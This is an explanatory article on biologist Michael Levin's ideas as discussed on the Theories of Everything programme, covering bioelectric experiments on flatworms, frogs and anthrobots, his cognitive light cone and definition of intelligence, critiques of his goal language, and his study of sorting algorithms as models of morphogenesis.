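# Michael Levin on Theories of Everything: diverse intelligence, agency and AI minds

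## The conversations and the biology behind them

Michael Levin is a developmental and synthetic biologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, and he argues that they do it with a degree of intelligence, because they have goals, keep memories and solve problems without a brain. Since 2021 he has explained this view in long interviews on Theories of Everything, a programme hosted by Curt Jaimungal. Levin now applies the same ideas to machines and to the question of which beings deserve moral concern, but his case starts from experiments on flatworms, newts, frogs and human cells.

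In Tufts University's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page about his laboratory, Levin describes himself as a computer engineer by training with a deep interest in the philosophy of mind. The fullest account of his career is Jaimungal's *Consciousness, Biology, Universal Mind, Emergence, Cancer Research* (2024), an interview of more than two hours. In it he says he expected to be thrown out of biology sooner or later and go back to writing code. Instead he opened a laboratory at the Forsyth Institute in Boston in September 2000, with one technician, and by 2024 it had about 42 people. He also directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts and, according to the Wyss Institute's *When Matter Makes Decisions*, is associate faculty at that Harvard institute.

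Jaimungal, who also made the documentary *Better Left Unsaid*, interviews researchers in physics, mathematics, consciousness and philosophy. He pitches the interviews to academics and graduate students as well as keen amateurs. Levin Lab's *Presentations*, Levin's dated list of his talks and interviews, includes most of his appearances on the programme.

| Date | Other guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|
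| November 2021 | None | Regeneration, consciousness and xenobots |
| June 2022 | Karl Friston, neuroscientist, and Chris Fields, independent researcher | Consciousness and the origins of cognition |
| November 2022 | Joscha Bach, AI researcher | Collective intelligence and agency |
| January 2024 | Gizem Gumuskaya and Angela Tung, from Levin's laboratory | Anthrobots, and embryos that develop better in groups |
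| June 2024 | None | Levin's research as a whole |
| February 2025 | Karl Friston | The free energy principle, Friston's theory of self-organisation |
| September 2025 | Anil Seth, neuroscientist | Whether brains are computers |
| October 2025 | None (12 minutes) | Intelligence and "Platonic space" |
| Undated | Anna Ciaunica, cognitive scientist | Selfhood and consciousness beyond the brain |

The February 2025 entry lists no guest, but its subject matches Jaimungal's episode *Michael Levin and Karl Friston*. The conversation with Ciaunica appears only in the Theories of Everything feed, as *Michael Levin Λ Anna Ciaunica*. Levin's list has several interviews for 2026, the latest on 10 March, but none with Jaimungal.

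### Bioelectricity and basal cognition

Every living cell keeps a small voltage, called its resting potential, across its outer membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels and pumps maintain this voltage by controlling the flow of ions, which are charged atoms such as potassium. Many cells also exchange ions directly with their neighbours through gap junctions, tiny pores that connect the insides of adjacent cells. Nerve cells use these channels, pumps and junctions to send fast pulses, while in skin or an embryo the voltages change slowly and form patterns across whole tissues. Bioelectricity is the general name for these voltages and currents.

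Biologists have known for over a century that all cells have a voltage across their membranes. Levin told Jaimungal that when he began his work, most people in the field thought this voltage was a by-product of cellular housekeeping. When he asked one scientist for a channel gene, the scientist wrote to Levin's supervisor to warn that Levin had had a breakdown.

Two early experiments explain why Levin persisted. In the first, Ivy Chen, a dental student, injected frog embryos with the instructions for a potassium channel and reported that they had developed black dots, which were eyes growing in the wrong places. The change in voltage had triggered eye formation, although the researchers had not specified which genes the cells should use or where they should go. In the second, Levin's group removed a proton pump that tadpoles need to regrow their tails, and regrowth stopped. They then put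 in a yeast pump with an unrelated structure but the same electrical effect, and the tails grew back. One reviewer advised them to drop the electricity from the paper because they had found the gene for tail regeneration, while the other advised them to drop the gene because one from yeast could replace it.

Levin also has a financial interest in regeneration through Morphoceuticals, a company he has with Tufts bioengineer David Kaplan that aims to regrow limbs. He disclosed this in the June 2024 interview. He reports that soaking tadpoles in a drug cocktail for an hour made them regrow their tails over eight days, at a stage when they normally cannot, and that a 24-hour treatment triggered a year and a half of leg growth in frogs. He said in the same interview that the work had moved on to mice, but that he was not yet claiming any results in them.

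Levin and others in a growing field use the term "basal cognition" for the simplest forms of memory, learning and goal-seeking, which cells and other brainless systems might have. He looks for cognition there because human minds evolved, and each one also develops from a single egg, and neither process has a moment at which cognition suddenly appears. Simpler systems should therefore have small versions of it. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026), a philosophical study of the field, gives an example from outside Levin's laboratory. In 2015, Gürol Süel's group showed that bacteria living in dense mats coordinate their metabolism by sending electrical signals through the mat using potassium channels. Levin says that even a gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off, can show six kinds of learning and memory, including Pavlovian conditioning.

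### Flatworms with two heads

The best-documented experiment Levin relies on used planarians, freshwater flatworms that can regrow a complete body from a fragment. *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), by Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, with Levin as senior author, reports the results. The researchers cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone. They kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions, then moved them to spring water and examined them on day 21. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% had grown a head at each end, 72% looked like normal worms, and the rest had no eyes.

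Octanol washes out of the tissue within a day. Yet when the team cut 100 two-headed worms again in plain water, all 100 regrew two heads, though nobody had edited their DNA. The team could repeat this over months until the worms were too small to cut.

The normal-looking worms were the stranger result. The team first thought the drug had somehow missed them, but when it cut 155 of them in plain water, 23% grew two heads, and the rest kept producing the same split in later rounds. Levin reversed the proportions when he told Jaimungal that 70% of treated worms grew two heads and 30% seemed unaffected. His main point still holds, because it depends only on the split recurring each time.

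Durant and colleagues found nothing unusual in the normal-looking worms' anatomy, in the head and tail genes they checked or in the distribution of dividing stem cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in the worms that later grew two heads, the tail end had a voltage like that of a head. The team then treated freshly cut two-headed worms with a drug that makes cells more negative inside. Of 102 treated worms, 34% grew back with one head and stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all 102 controls stayed two-headed. This is strong evidence that voltage helps to cause the body plan and does not merely accompany it. The control was incomplete, since two thirds of the treated worms did not reset. The dye also reads only the outermost few layers of cells.

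A plain mechanistic account would begin with Wnt, a chemical signalling pathway. According to *Does regeneration recapitulate phylogeny?*, it is well established that Wnt sets the head-to-tail axis in planarians, with either a voltage difference or the transport of a signalling molecule to the wound as the trigger. *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, a critique of a related paper from Levin's group, points out that worms also grow a second head when researchers block beta-catenin, a protein in that pathway. On this view, the worm contains a switch with two stable settings, like a memory circuit in a computer, and octanol flips the switch in some animals and leaves it unstable in others.

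Durant and colleagues objected that the Wnt models of the time could not explain why the change lasts, why the outcome is random or why voltage can undo it. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to look for a better mechanism and not, by itself, a reason to adopt a psychology of worms. Levin's own group has worked on such a mechanism. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019) built a computer model that accounts for head and tail outcomes under a wide range of chemical and electrical treatments, and their tests of its predictions suggested that the nervous system is a source of instructions for the head-tail axis.

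Planarians that reproduce by tearing themselves in half pass on every mutation that does not kill the cell, so their genomes are a mess, yet they regenerate better than almost any other animal. To explain this, Levin suggests that where development can repair the effects of bad genes, natural selection cannot easily act on those genes and ends up improving the repair process instead. His group has simulated this on computers. If the idea is right, species with messier genomes should be better at repair, ecology permitting. As of June 2024, Levin knew of nobody who had compared species to test this.

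### Newt kidneys and frog tumours

The following account of the newt and cancer work is Levin's, as he gave it to Jaimungal. If an experimenter stops a newt's egg from dividing while it copies its DNA, the animal grows up with extra sets of chromosomes and larger cells, but its body is of normal size. In cross-section, a tubule in a newt's kidney normally has eight to ten cells in a ring around a hollow centre. When the cells are larger, fewer make up a ring of the same size. When they are gigantic, a single cell bends around itself, leaving the hollow in the middle.

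Levin puts great weight on that last step. He agrees that complexity arising from simple rules is not intelligence. But a ring of many cells depends on communication between them, while a single bent cell depends on its internal skeleton, so the newt reaches the same end by different means in a situation it has never met. This is close to how he defines intelligence. A mechanist would reply that feedback is enough to explain the result. If the tissue responds to the width of the tube, or to tension in its wall, the same rule could produce ten small cells or one large one without anything in the embryo selecting a method. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing what the cells sense and whether they also cope with disturbances that no such rule covers.

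In the cancer experiments, which began around 2010, Levin's students put human cancer genes into frog embryos. Cells carrying such genes tend to form tumours. The students kept the cells in close electrical connection with their neighbours, without targeting the cancer-causing proteins, and the cells made ordinary skin and muscle. Conversely, normal cells that received the wrong electrical cues began to behave like spreading melanoma, although their genes were undamaged.

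According to Levin, a cell cut off from the electrical network falls back to the goals of a single-celled creature. He calls the reach of goals in space and time the cognitive light cone, and says that cancer cells are no more selfish than others and "just have smaller selves". A shorter, mechanical explanation is that resting voltage helps to control cell division, as Clarence Cone proposed in 1971 and Levin acknowledges he did. If so, restoring the voltage should restrain the growth regardless of the size of the cell's self. Both explanations lead to much the same treatment, so success in patients would not show which is right. By 2024 the laboratory had moved from frogs to human tumour cells in culture.

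### Xenobots and anthrobots

In the remaining experiments, researchers studied what cells do outside the body they evolved to build. Douglas Blackiston, in Levin's group, took early frog embryos and removed cells that were on their way to becoming skin. Josh Bongard and Sam Kriegman at the University of Vermont ran the computer simulations. The removed cells gathered into small constructs, called xenobots, that swim and, when given loose skin cells, assemble more xenobots.

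Some biologists were unimpressed, because the top layer of a frog embryo, the "animal cap", is well known to reorganise in a dish. So Levin looked for the starting material least like a frog embryo and chose adult human cells. Gizem Gumuskaya developed a way to let cells from donated windpipes, often from elderly patients, assemble into moving constructs called anthrobots. She and Levin then grew a layer of human neurons in a dish, scratched a gap through it and added anthrobots. A cluster settled in the gap, and when the researchers lifted the cluster out four days later, the neurons had joined up across the gap.

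Much of this has an ordinary explanation. Frog embryo skin and human windpipe both carry cilia, tiny beating hairs that move fluid, and a loose ball of such cells will swim. Swimming balls push loose cells into heaps, and embryonic cells in a heap stick together. A cluster of living cells might help the neurons grow by serving as a physical bridge or by releasing substances that encourage growth. An inert plug of the same shape tests the first possibility, and fluid from a culture of windpipe cells tests the second.

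Levin asks where the form and behaviour of xenobots and anthrobots come from, since natural selection never acted on them as such. He tentatively proposes a "Platonic space" of patterns that physical things can draw on. But selection did act on their cells for hundreds of millions of years, giving them cilia, adhesion and responses to injury, which they keep in the dish. Jaimungal raised a related objection when Levin said his team had had no idea the anthrobots would repair nerve tissue. He suggested that they must have had some idea, or they wouldn't have tested it. Levin conceded that he had expected some helpful effect on nearby human cells, and that the scratch was a convenient first thing to try.

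### Where the results end and the reading begins

Levin accepts that each of these experiments has a physical explanation, but he defends his own vocabulary because it is useful. He told Jaimungal that one could describe a chess game by the movements of its atoms, but the description would be almost no help in playing the next game. He offers the flatworms as proof that his vocabulary does help. Biologists had described two-headed planarians in the early 1900s, but as far as he knows nobody cut them again until his laboratory did in 2009, because everyone assumed that a normal genome would restore a normal worm. Thinking of the body plan as a memory gives a biologist a reason to test that assumption.

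According to his laboratory's page at Tufts University, different ion channels and different ions can also produce the same anatomical result, as long as they produce the right voltage. This supports explaining the result by voltage patterns rather than single molecules. It does not show that cognition is involved, because voltage is also a physical quantity, and engineers use voltages to explain circuits without assuming that the circuits have preferences.

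Rorot accepts that the flatworm results are evidence against the idea that genes directly specify the body plan. But in his analysis, the claim that cells are information-processing agents comparable to whole organisms rests partly on experiment and partly on stipulation. Researchers in basal cognition often find a structure in a simple organism that nervous systems also have, and infer that it does the same job there. Such guesses can lead to good experiments, but it would be circular to attribute a property to simple organisms because brains have it and then use it as evidence about brains. Rorot thinks Levin's work has better independent support than "plant neurobiology", where such support is lacking. He also reports that one of the most serious criticisms of basal cognition is that it has so far failed to produce results of direct use to neuroscientists. He suggests treating flatworms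 and bacteria as additional model organisms for neuroscience, which researchers could do without first agreeing that a cell has a mind.

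## Intelligence, agency and the cognitive light cone

Levin prefers to ask which problems a cell can solve, and how well, rather than argue about whether it has a mind, because an experimenter can answer the first question. He takes his working definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James. As Levin put it to Jaimungal, intelligence is some degree of the ability "to reach the same goal by different means". This definition doesn't depend on whether the thing has a brain, or on whether it evolved or was engineered.

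It does assume that the thing has a goal. Levin takes this word from control engineering, where a goal is a state that a system acts to reach and restore. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it reads the temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off and reads again. Agency is the capacity to pursue such goals, and for Levin it comes in degrees, from the thermostat upwards.

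### Putting a barrier in the way

The definition leads to an experiment. An observer first guesses which space the system is working in. For a dog this is ordinary space, for a cell it may be the range of genes it could switch on, and for a growing limb it is anatomical space, the set of possible body shapes. The observer then guesses the system's goal and how well the system can reach it. Finally, the observer blocks the usual route or pushes the system off course, and watches what happens. If the system reaches the same end by another route, the observer could have predicted this from the guessed goal, but not by assuming that the system follows a fixed sequence of steps.

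James compared iron filings moving towards a magnet with Romeo moving towards Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he finds a way over or around it. In an undated lecture, *TAME video my recording trimmed*, Levin makes the same point with animals on opposite sides of a fence. To get round it, an animal must first move away from what it wants, and he treats the ability to do so as a rough measure of intelligence.

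This is how Levin separates intelligence from the complexity that simple rules can produce. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), a defence of goal language, Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik accept that observation alone cannot reveal intelligence; someone has to disturb the system. Levin's usual example is the newt's kidney tubule, which keeps its width when its cells become gigantic.

Another example comes from planarians, a kind of flatworm. When Levin's group put them in barium, which blocks the channels through which cells pass potassium, their heads disintegrated. The worms then changed the activity of relatively few genes and grew new heads that tolerated barium. Planarians do not encounter barium in the wild, so Levin argues that they cannot have evolved a ready-made response to it. But he also suggests that the cells may have responded to barium as they would to other kinds of over-excitation,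 a stress their ancestors did encounter. If so, an inherited response that works against many stresses could explain much of the result. Testing poisons that harm the worms in unrelated ways would show how broad that response is.

Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, built these ideas into a general framework called TAME. It is "technological" because it ranks systems by the tools that work best on them. Changing what a mechanical clock does requires altering its parts, but a thermostat can be changed through its setting, a dog through rewards, and a human perhaps through a good argument. The further along this scale a system lies, the less someone needs to know about its internal workings to change what it does. For example, people have trained pigeons to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts without directly manipulating their neurons. The scale can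 also give a reason not to describe a system in mental terms. A thermos keeps hot things hot and cold things cold, but supposing that it knows the difference doesn't help anyone build a better one.

### The cognitive light cone

James's definition concerns how well a system reaches its goals, but Levin also wanted a way to compare how large those goals are. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, a paper that links the size of goals to care, most existing measures of intelligence are tied to a particular kind of animal. Even comparing an octopus with a dog is hard, and engineered organisms have no close relatives to compare them with.

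In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could have influenced it or that it could influence, given that nothing travels faster than light. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), Levin borrowed the term for a boundary around an agent, which he defined as the most distant set of events, in space and time, that the agent can measure and tries to regulate. His diagram shows all three dimensions of space on one axis and time on the other, with memory extending into the past and anticipation into the future. In his 2022 paper, he clarified that the boundary marks the scale of an agent's goals and not the range of its senses, since a person can see a star without having any goals that involve it. By June 2024 he was describing the cone more briefly, as the size of the largest goal an agent can pursue.

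A bacterium has a very small cone. It works to improve a few conditions at its own surface, such as the local concentration of sugar. It can swim towards food because a delay in its chemical sensing acts as a brief memory, which lets it detect whether conditions are improving. Nothing suggests that it can work towards a goal a metre away or a week ahead.

The cells that build a salamander's limb have a larger cognitive light cone together than any of them has alone. Wherever the limb is cut, the remaining cells regrow about the right amount and stop. Levin treats the finished limb, with the right size and number of fingers, as their goal. No single cell could have this goal, because the length of a limb is not a property of a cell. The goal belongs to the group, whose cells exchange electrical and chemical signals and so respond to events far beyond their own surfaces. On the diagram, the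 group's cone is at least as wide as a limb and as long as the time it takes to grow one.

Human cones are far larger. People draw on about a century of memory, by Levin's estimate, and plan decades ahead, sometimes for the whole planet. Some are troubled that the sun will burn out. Levin reasons that a fish can succeed at surviving, because it looks only a short way ahead and will usually live that long. Humans can see past the end of their own lives, so they know they will eventually fail to survive, and this may push them to put other goals first. On this view, one body contains many overlapping agents, so a person's cells also pursue much smaller goals of their own.

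### Cancer and the size of the self

In Levin's account, cancer reverses this process. A disconnected cell falls back to single-celled goals, and its cone shrinks in space because it can no longer detect or affect anything far away. The cone also shrinks in time. Healthy tissues carry out repairs that can keep a human body alive for a century, whereas a tumour may kill its host, and therefore itself, within a year. The change can also be partial, as in teratomas, tumours whose cells still build tissues such as teeth, hair and muscle but no longer build a body.

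Many researchers model cancer with game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and treat a tumour cell as a cheat that has stopped cooperating. Levin holds that healthy cells are just as selfish, but that a healthy cell's self includes the organ around it, while a cancer cell treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. When Jaimungal asked whether every organism is then equally selfish, Levin broadly agreed, adding that agents also act on things other than self-interest.

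A game theorist could reply that "selfish" in these models describes only who gains, so a cell that multiplies while its neighbours lose out is selfish whatever the size of its self. The more useful difference between the two accounts is in what they imply about causes and treatment. If cancer cells are irreversibly damaged, doctors should kill them, but if they are mainly disconnected, it might be enough to reconnect them, as Levin's students tried to do in frogs. Levin also cites experiments in which plastic barriers between cells caused tumours, while the same plastic in powdered form did not. This suggests that the plastic's shape mattered more than its chemistry. A barrier would cut cells off from one another, but a solid sheet also provokes scarring and long-lasting inflammation, which could promote tumours without changing a cell's goals.

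### What the cone measures

In 2019 Levin called the measure "semi-quantitative", and his numbers were illustrative. He put human memory at roughly a hundred years, and thought nobody could make a dog care about events two weeks ahead or several miles away. He asked for behavioural data from real organisms, AI systems, tumours and single cancer cells to fill in the diagrams. In June 2024 he told Jaimungal that a cone's size cannot be read directly from measurements, and that finding out what an agent cares about takes many experiments.

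The cone's size is hard to measure precisely. It depends on the largest goal a system can pursue, and failing to find a larger one does not show that none exists. The units are also unclear. The diagram uses ordinary distance, but Levin says that limb cells work in anatomical space, where the distance between a stump and a hand is a difference in shape, not a length in centimetres. Size is also a poor guide to sophistication, although Levin's 2019 paper uses the cone to define it. A thermostat that heats a cathedral controls a larger space than a mouse looking for crumbs in a kitchen, but the mouse is much better at solving problems. James's definition would rank the two correctly, so it and the cone need to be used together.

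Jaimungal also asked how anyone can call one agent "higher" than another. Points on a plane, unlike numbers on a line, have no order unless someone adds a rule for ranking them. Likewise, a creature with a long memory and a small territory is neither above nor below one with a short memory and a large territory. Levin agreed at once and blamed "bad vocabulary". He uses "higher level" to mean only that one thing is made of others, as a tissue is made of cells, not that it is cleverer or more valuable.

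Levin also told Jaimungal that a focus on problem-solving misses play and emotion. This omission can be easy to miss because he often describes the light cone as the range of things an agent "cares" about or finds "stressful". In Levin's 2022 paper, stress is a system's response to the gap between its present state and its goal, which pushes it to act. A thermostat in a cold room has such a gap, but whether anything feels bad is a separate question. Apart from some closing remarks, the 2019 paper makes no claims about experience.

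### Estimates and observers

Levin told Jaimungal that any score for intelligence is the observer's best guess about the problem-solving to expect from a system, not a property of the system itself, and so "you are taking an IQ test yourself". His example is someone who looks at a human brain and sees a good paperweight. The brain can hold down paper, but the judgement mostly shows how little the observer knows. He thinks biologists often make this mistake when they say that a tissue cannot do something, when they have not found the right signal to give it.

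This is sensible advice for experimenters, but Levin overstates it. The paperweight story works only because the brain has abilities that the observer missed. If intelligence were only an observer's guess, the guess could not be wrong. It is more consistent to say that the abilities belong to the system and only the estimate of them depends on the observer. Levin and Resnik leave the matter unsettled. They call the detection of agency both "fallible" and "not objective", although it can be fallible only if there is something to detect.

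The claim also makes high estimates hard to refute, because when a tissue fails a test, a defender can always say that the experimenter tested it in the wrong way. Levin's safeguard is to have researchers with different estimates both do experiments, then judge the estimates by which one leads to more discoveries. He accepts that he could lose this comparison. He told Jaimungal that if he spent his time writing poems to a rock and nothing came of it, his opponent would be right.

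### Jaimungal's objections

Jaimungal first pressed Levin on the word "means" by imagining a poor child from Saskatoon and a rich one from the San Francisco Bay Area. The rich child has many more ways to reach any goal, so James's definition seems to make that child more intelligent by luck of birth. Levin replied that the fault would lie with whoever made the estimate, since another observer might see that the poor child would do remarkable things in different surroundings. This gives the right verdict but changes the definition, because intelligence now depends on what someone would do with other resources as well as on the routes open to them today. A fair test would therefore give both children the same resources before putting the barrier in place. Tests of cells need the same care, because a tissue may fail for lack of oxygen or food.

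Jaimungal then challenged the idea that cognition is a spectrum. He argued that if anything with non-zero cognition is cognitive, just as physicists call a particle with any charge charged, then a rock has hopes and dreams, if only a tiny fraction of a person's. Levin accepted the conclusion and said that nothing in this universe has zero cognition. He answered the objection that the word then means nothing with the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. If a friend asks for help with a pile of sand, the helper needs to know whether to bring tweezers, a shovel or a bulldozer. For Levin, the useful question about a system is likewise what kind of cognition it has and how much, because the answer tells a researcher which tools to use.

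That reply preserves the scale, but the claim about rocks then explains nothing, and Levin conceded that calling everything cognitive does not help by itself. In 2026 he and Resnik were more cautious. They wrote that to have any intelligence, a system needs at least persistence, which means it keeps working towards a goal, and plasticity, which means it can reach that goal from different starting points. A thermostat qualifies but a piece of granite does not, and they said they were not defending panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter. This is compatible with the earlier claim about rocks if granite can have cognition without intelligence, but then the lowest end of the cognitive scale involves no problem-solving.

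Levin drew his reason for denying a zero from physics, where many theories include a principle of least action. In mechanics, the action of a path is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole journey. In the simplest cases, an object follows a path that makes this total as small as possible. Levin called such principles "the tiniest hopes and dreams that there are". He had asked his collaborator Chris Fields whether a universe could lack them, and Fields had said it could only if nothing ever happened in it.

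Jaimungal disagreed with Fields. He argued that putting a minus sign in front of the action turns the same physics into a principle of greatest effort, so the apparent aim depends on how someone writes the equation. He added that some approaches to quantum field theory do not start from a quantity to minimise. He also cited the researcher Gabriele Carcassi, who holds that some systems obeying Newton's laws do not fit the Hamiltonian form of mechanics, another standard way of writing the equations of motion. Levin did not defend the principle, saying that the argument was beyond him, and suggested inviting Fields to debate the point.

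The idea also fails Levin's own test. A falling stone obeys the principle of least action, but if it lands on a ledge, it stays there instead of finding another way down. James would have classed it with the iron filings. However, Levin's case for cells and tissues does not depend on the principle, and little else in his framework does.

### Useful goals and real goals

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) make a more damaging criticism, even though they think that talk of goals is often helpful. They name Levin as a prime example of a biologist whose meaning is unclear. They point out that "the heart is for pumping blood" is a handy summary of a mechanism that would take a book to describe, and such summaries can also suggest good hypotheses. The danger is that people forget that the mechanism is only being described as if it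 had a goal. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which hid a more complicated arrangement in which the workers collectively control her.

Bourrat and Barron propose their own test for whether something is a candidate for having goals. It qualifies if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal environment. Most whole organisms pass, as do many cells and honey bee colonies. Tissues and organs generally fail. A skin graft, for example, dies unless it gets a blood supply. In their view, a goal that seems to belong to such a part belongs to the larger whole.

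By that standard, the limb cells at the centre of Levin's account have no goal, but the salamander may. In one of his own examples, which fits this reading well, a tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into a limb, suggesting that the surrounding body helps determine the outcome. But Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of survival and reproduction, whereas Levin asks whether a group of cells corrects its shape. A part can do that even if it could not live alone, just as a thermostat can control temperature even though it needs a heater.

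Levin and Resnik published their defence three months before this criticism, but it already contains Levin's answer. They write that a goal exists wherever the tools of goal-based science give good prediction and control. They accept that a discovery can always be explained chemically afterwards, but ask which description led researchers to it. In his laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Levin calls this standard "pre-invention", meaning how far a way of thinking helps people find and make new things. He and Resnik admit that the standard can take decades to apply, and suggest efficiency as a quicker sign. If a small, simple signal produces a whole eye or leg, the experimenter has probably found the right level at which to deal with the tissue.

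Neither standard shows that the goals are real. Bourrat and Barron agree that goal language can be fruitful, even for genes, which fail their test. False ideas can also lead to true discoveries, as when Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly treating heat as a fluid. Efficiency is no better as a sign, since one match can start a forest fire and nobody takes this as evidence that the forest had a goal. Levin and Resnik define a goal by its usefulness, so they can still say that the goals are real, but then "real" means no more than "useful", which Bourrat and Barron have already granted. Levin wrote in 2022 that researchers can explore his hypotheses about bioelectricity without accepting that there are minds everywhere.

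Better evidence would come from inside the tissue. An engineer can point to the part of a thermostat that holds the setting, change it and predict the new temperature. The voltage pattern in Levin's flatworms may be such a part, because changing it briefly can change what the worms build from then on. But a brief change can also have a lasting effect on a simple two-way switch. To show that the pattern is a goal in the engineer's sense, researchers would need to find a mechanism that compares the tissue's present shape with the pattern and acts on the difference.

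## Sorting algorithms, Platonic space and agency in machines

Levin looked for goal-like behaviour in something with no undiscovered parts, because when a tissue does something clever, a sceptic can always say that biologists have not yet found the mechanism. He chose sorting algorithms, short programs that put a list in order, which computer science students have studied for decades. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tested three of them in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*.

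Bubble sort is the simplest. The program compares the first two numbers in a list and swaps them if the left one is larger. It then compares the second and third, and so on to the end. Starting from 2 4 6 3 5 1, the first pass makes three swaps and gives 2 4 3 5 1 6, with the largest number in its final place. The program repeats this until a pass makes no swaps.

Zhang and colleagues took control away from the central program and had each number in a list of 100 run its own copy of a rule. They called these numbers "cells", after the cells that arrange organs in order along a tadpole's body.

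- **Bubble sort:** a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.
- **Insertion sort:** a cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- **Selection sort:** a cell can jump. It tries the leftmost place first, swaps with the number there if that number is larger, and otherwise tries the next place along.

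All three versions sorted the list completely. The new bubble and insertion sorts took fewer steps than the standard ones when comparisons were counted as well as swaps. The new selection sort was less efficient, with about 11 times as many swaps as the standard version.

### Broken cells

The team then broke as many as three cells in each list. Some broken cells could not start a swap but could still be moved by other cells, and some could not move at all. None of the rules checks whether a swap has happened. Even so, the lists ended up in better order than when a central program did the sorting. With three movable broken cells, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 errors, meaning places where the order breaks, and selection sort left 13.24. With three immovable ones, selection sort did better, leaving 2.91 errors to bubble sort's 5.37.

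Levin is more interested in how the lists changed during sorting. Their order sometimes got worse before it got better, which he calls delayed gratification and compares to an animal walking away from food to get round a fence. The team's index of this divides each improvement in order by the decline before it. For bubble sort the index rose from 0.24 with no broken cells to 0.37 with three, and for insertion sort it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues took the rises as evidence that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random.

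But whether the list goes backwards depends on how one measures order. The list 3 4 1 2 has one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, 4 and 1. Swapping them gives 3 1 4 2, which has two such pairs. Yet the total number of pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not, falls from four to three. By that count, every swap in bubble sort is an improvement, with or without broken cells, because the rule only swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.

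A defender could reply that a dog going round a fence also gets steadily closer to its food, measured along its path. But the dog changes course because of the fence, whereas a number beside a broken cell follows the same rule as before. The index is also well above zero when nothing is broken.

### Mixed lists

Once each number had its own rule, the team could mix rules in one list. They called a number's rule its "algotype" and assigned algotypes at random. The mixed lists still sorted completely, unless one algotype sorted upwards and the other downwards. Those lists settled into a partly ordered state.

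The team also measured clustering with what they call the aggregation value, which is in effect the chance that a cell's neighbour has the same algotype. This value can rise and fall, as in the following small example. S marks a selection cell, B marks a bubble cell, and the selection cells move first.

| Stage | List | Neighbouring pairs that match |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2B 4S 6B 3B 5S 1S | 2 of 5 (0.4) |
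| After two selection swaps | 1S 4S 5S 3B 6B 2B | 4 of 5 (0.8) |
| Sorted | 1S 2B 3B 4S 5S 6B | 2 of 5 (0.4) |

The 1 jumps to the front and the 5 swaps with the 6, which puts the selection cells together. The 3 and the 2 then move left one place at a time and split up the group.

The full lists followed the same curve. Clustering began at 0.5, rose and returned to 0.5, because a cell's algotype had nothing to do with its value. As a control, the team gave cells two different labels but the same rule. These are the average peaks over 100 runs:

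| Mix | Peak clustering | Control peak | Progress through the sort at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, between 4 and 12 extra matches per hundred. A caption in the paper gives different figures, with the control near 0.5 and the mixed lists peaking at 0.6. The figures may differ because clustering varies by chance during a run, so each run's highest point is above 0.5, while averaging across runs smooths out that variation.

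### Is it only speed?

In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin said it felt like "uncovering hidden motivations". Solms, a neuropsychologist, suggested that cells end up beside their own kind because such neighbours are more predictable, and Levin had reached the same idea. Levin also raised this idea with the neuroscientist Karl Friston in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Friston said that one may describe the sorting as inference by the cells, but that one can simulate similar self-organising systems without this description.

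The small example suggests a plainer explanation. Selection cells can jump across the list, while bubble cells move one place at a time, so the selection cells arrive early and together. A list of selection cells alone needs about 1,096 swaps, against 2,449 for bubble cells and 2,483 for insertion cells. To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues used ten copies each of the numbers 1 to 10, so that cells of equal value could stay grouped by algotype even in a sorted list. In both mixes that included selection sort, clustering was highest at the end. In the mix of bubble and insertion sort, which need similar numbers of swaps, it peaked 13% of the way through. The team accepted that differences in speed could explain the clustering.

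Levin told Solms that cells cluster even more when the list allows repeated numbers. In the published figures, peak clustering rose in only one of the three mixes, from 0.69 to 0.71, and fell slightly in the other two.

Timing could still explain the clustering, even though bubble and insertion cells cluster only weakly. Insertion cells wait for everything on their left to be in order, while bubble cells start moving all over the list at once. Researchers could test this directly by slowing the selection cells until they kept pace with the bubble cells, and separately by slowing half the cells in a list that uses only bubble sort. If speed is the cause, clustering should disappear in the first case and appear in the second. Nobody seems to have published either test.

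Another objection is that giving each number its own rule creates a different algorithm. The forum user vladiim credits this point to the podcaster Brett Hall in the thread *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* Researchers have known for decades that many simple agents following local rules can produce surprising patterns. The objection is fair against the clustering result, because standard bubble sort has no neighbours with different rules. It is weaker against delayed gratification, which the team also found in the standard versions.

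Levin told Thought Economics, an interview site, that sorting algorithms "do things that are not in the code". The paper is more careful, stating that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. The clustering was unexpected, but it is still a consequence of the code.

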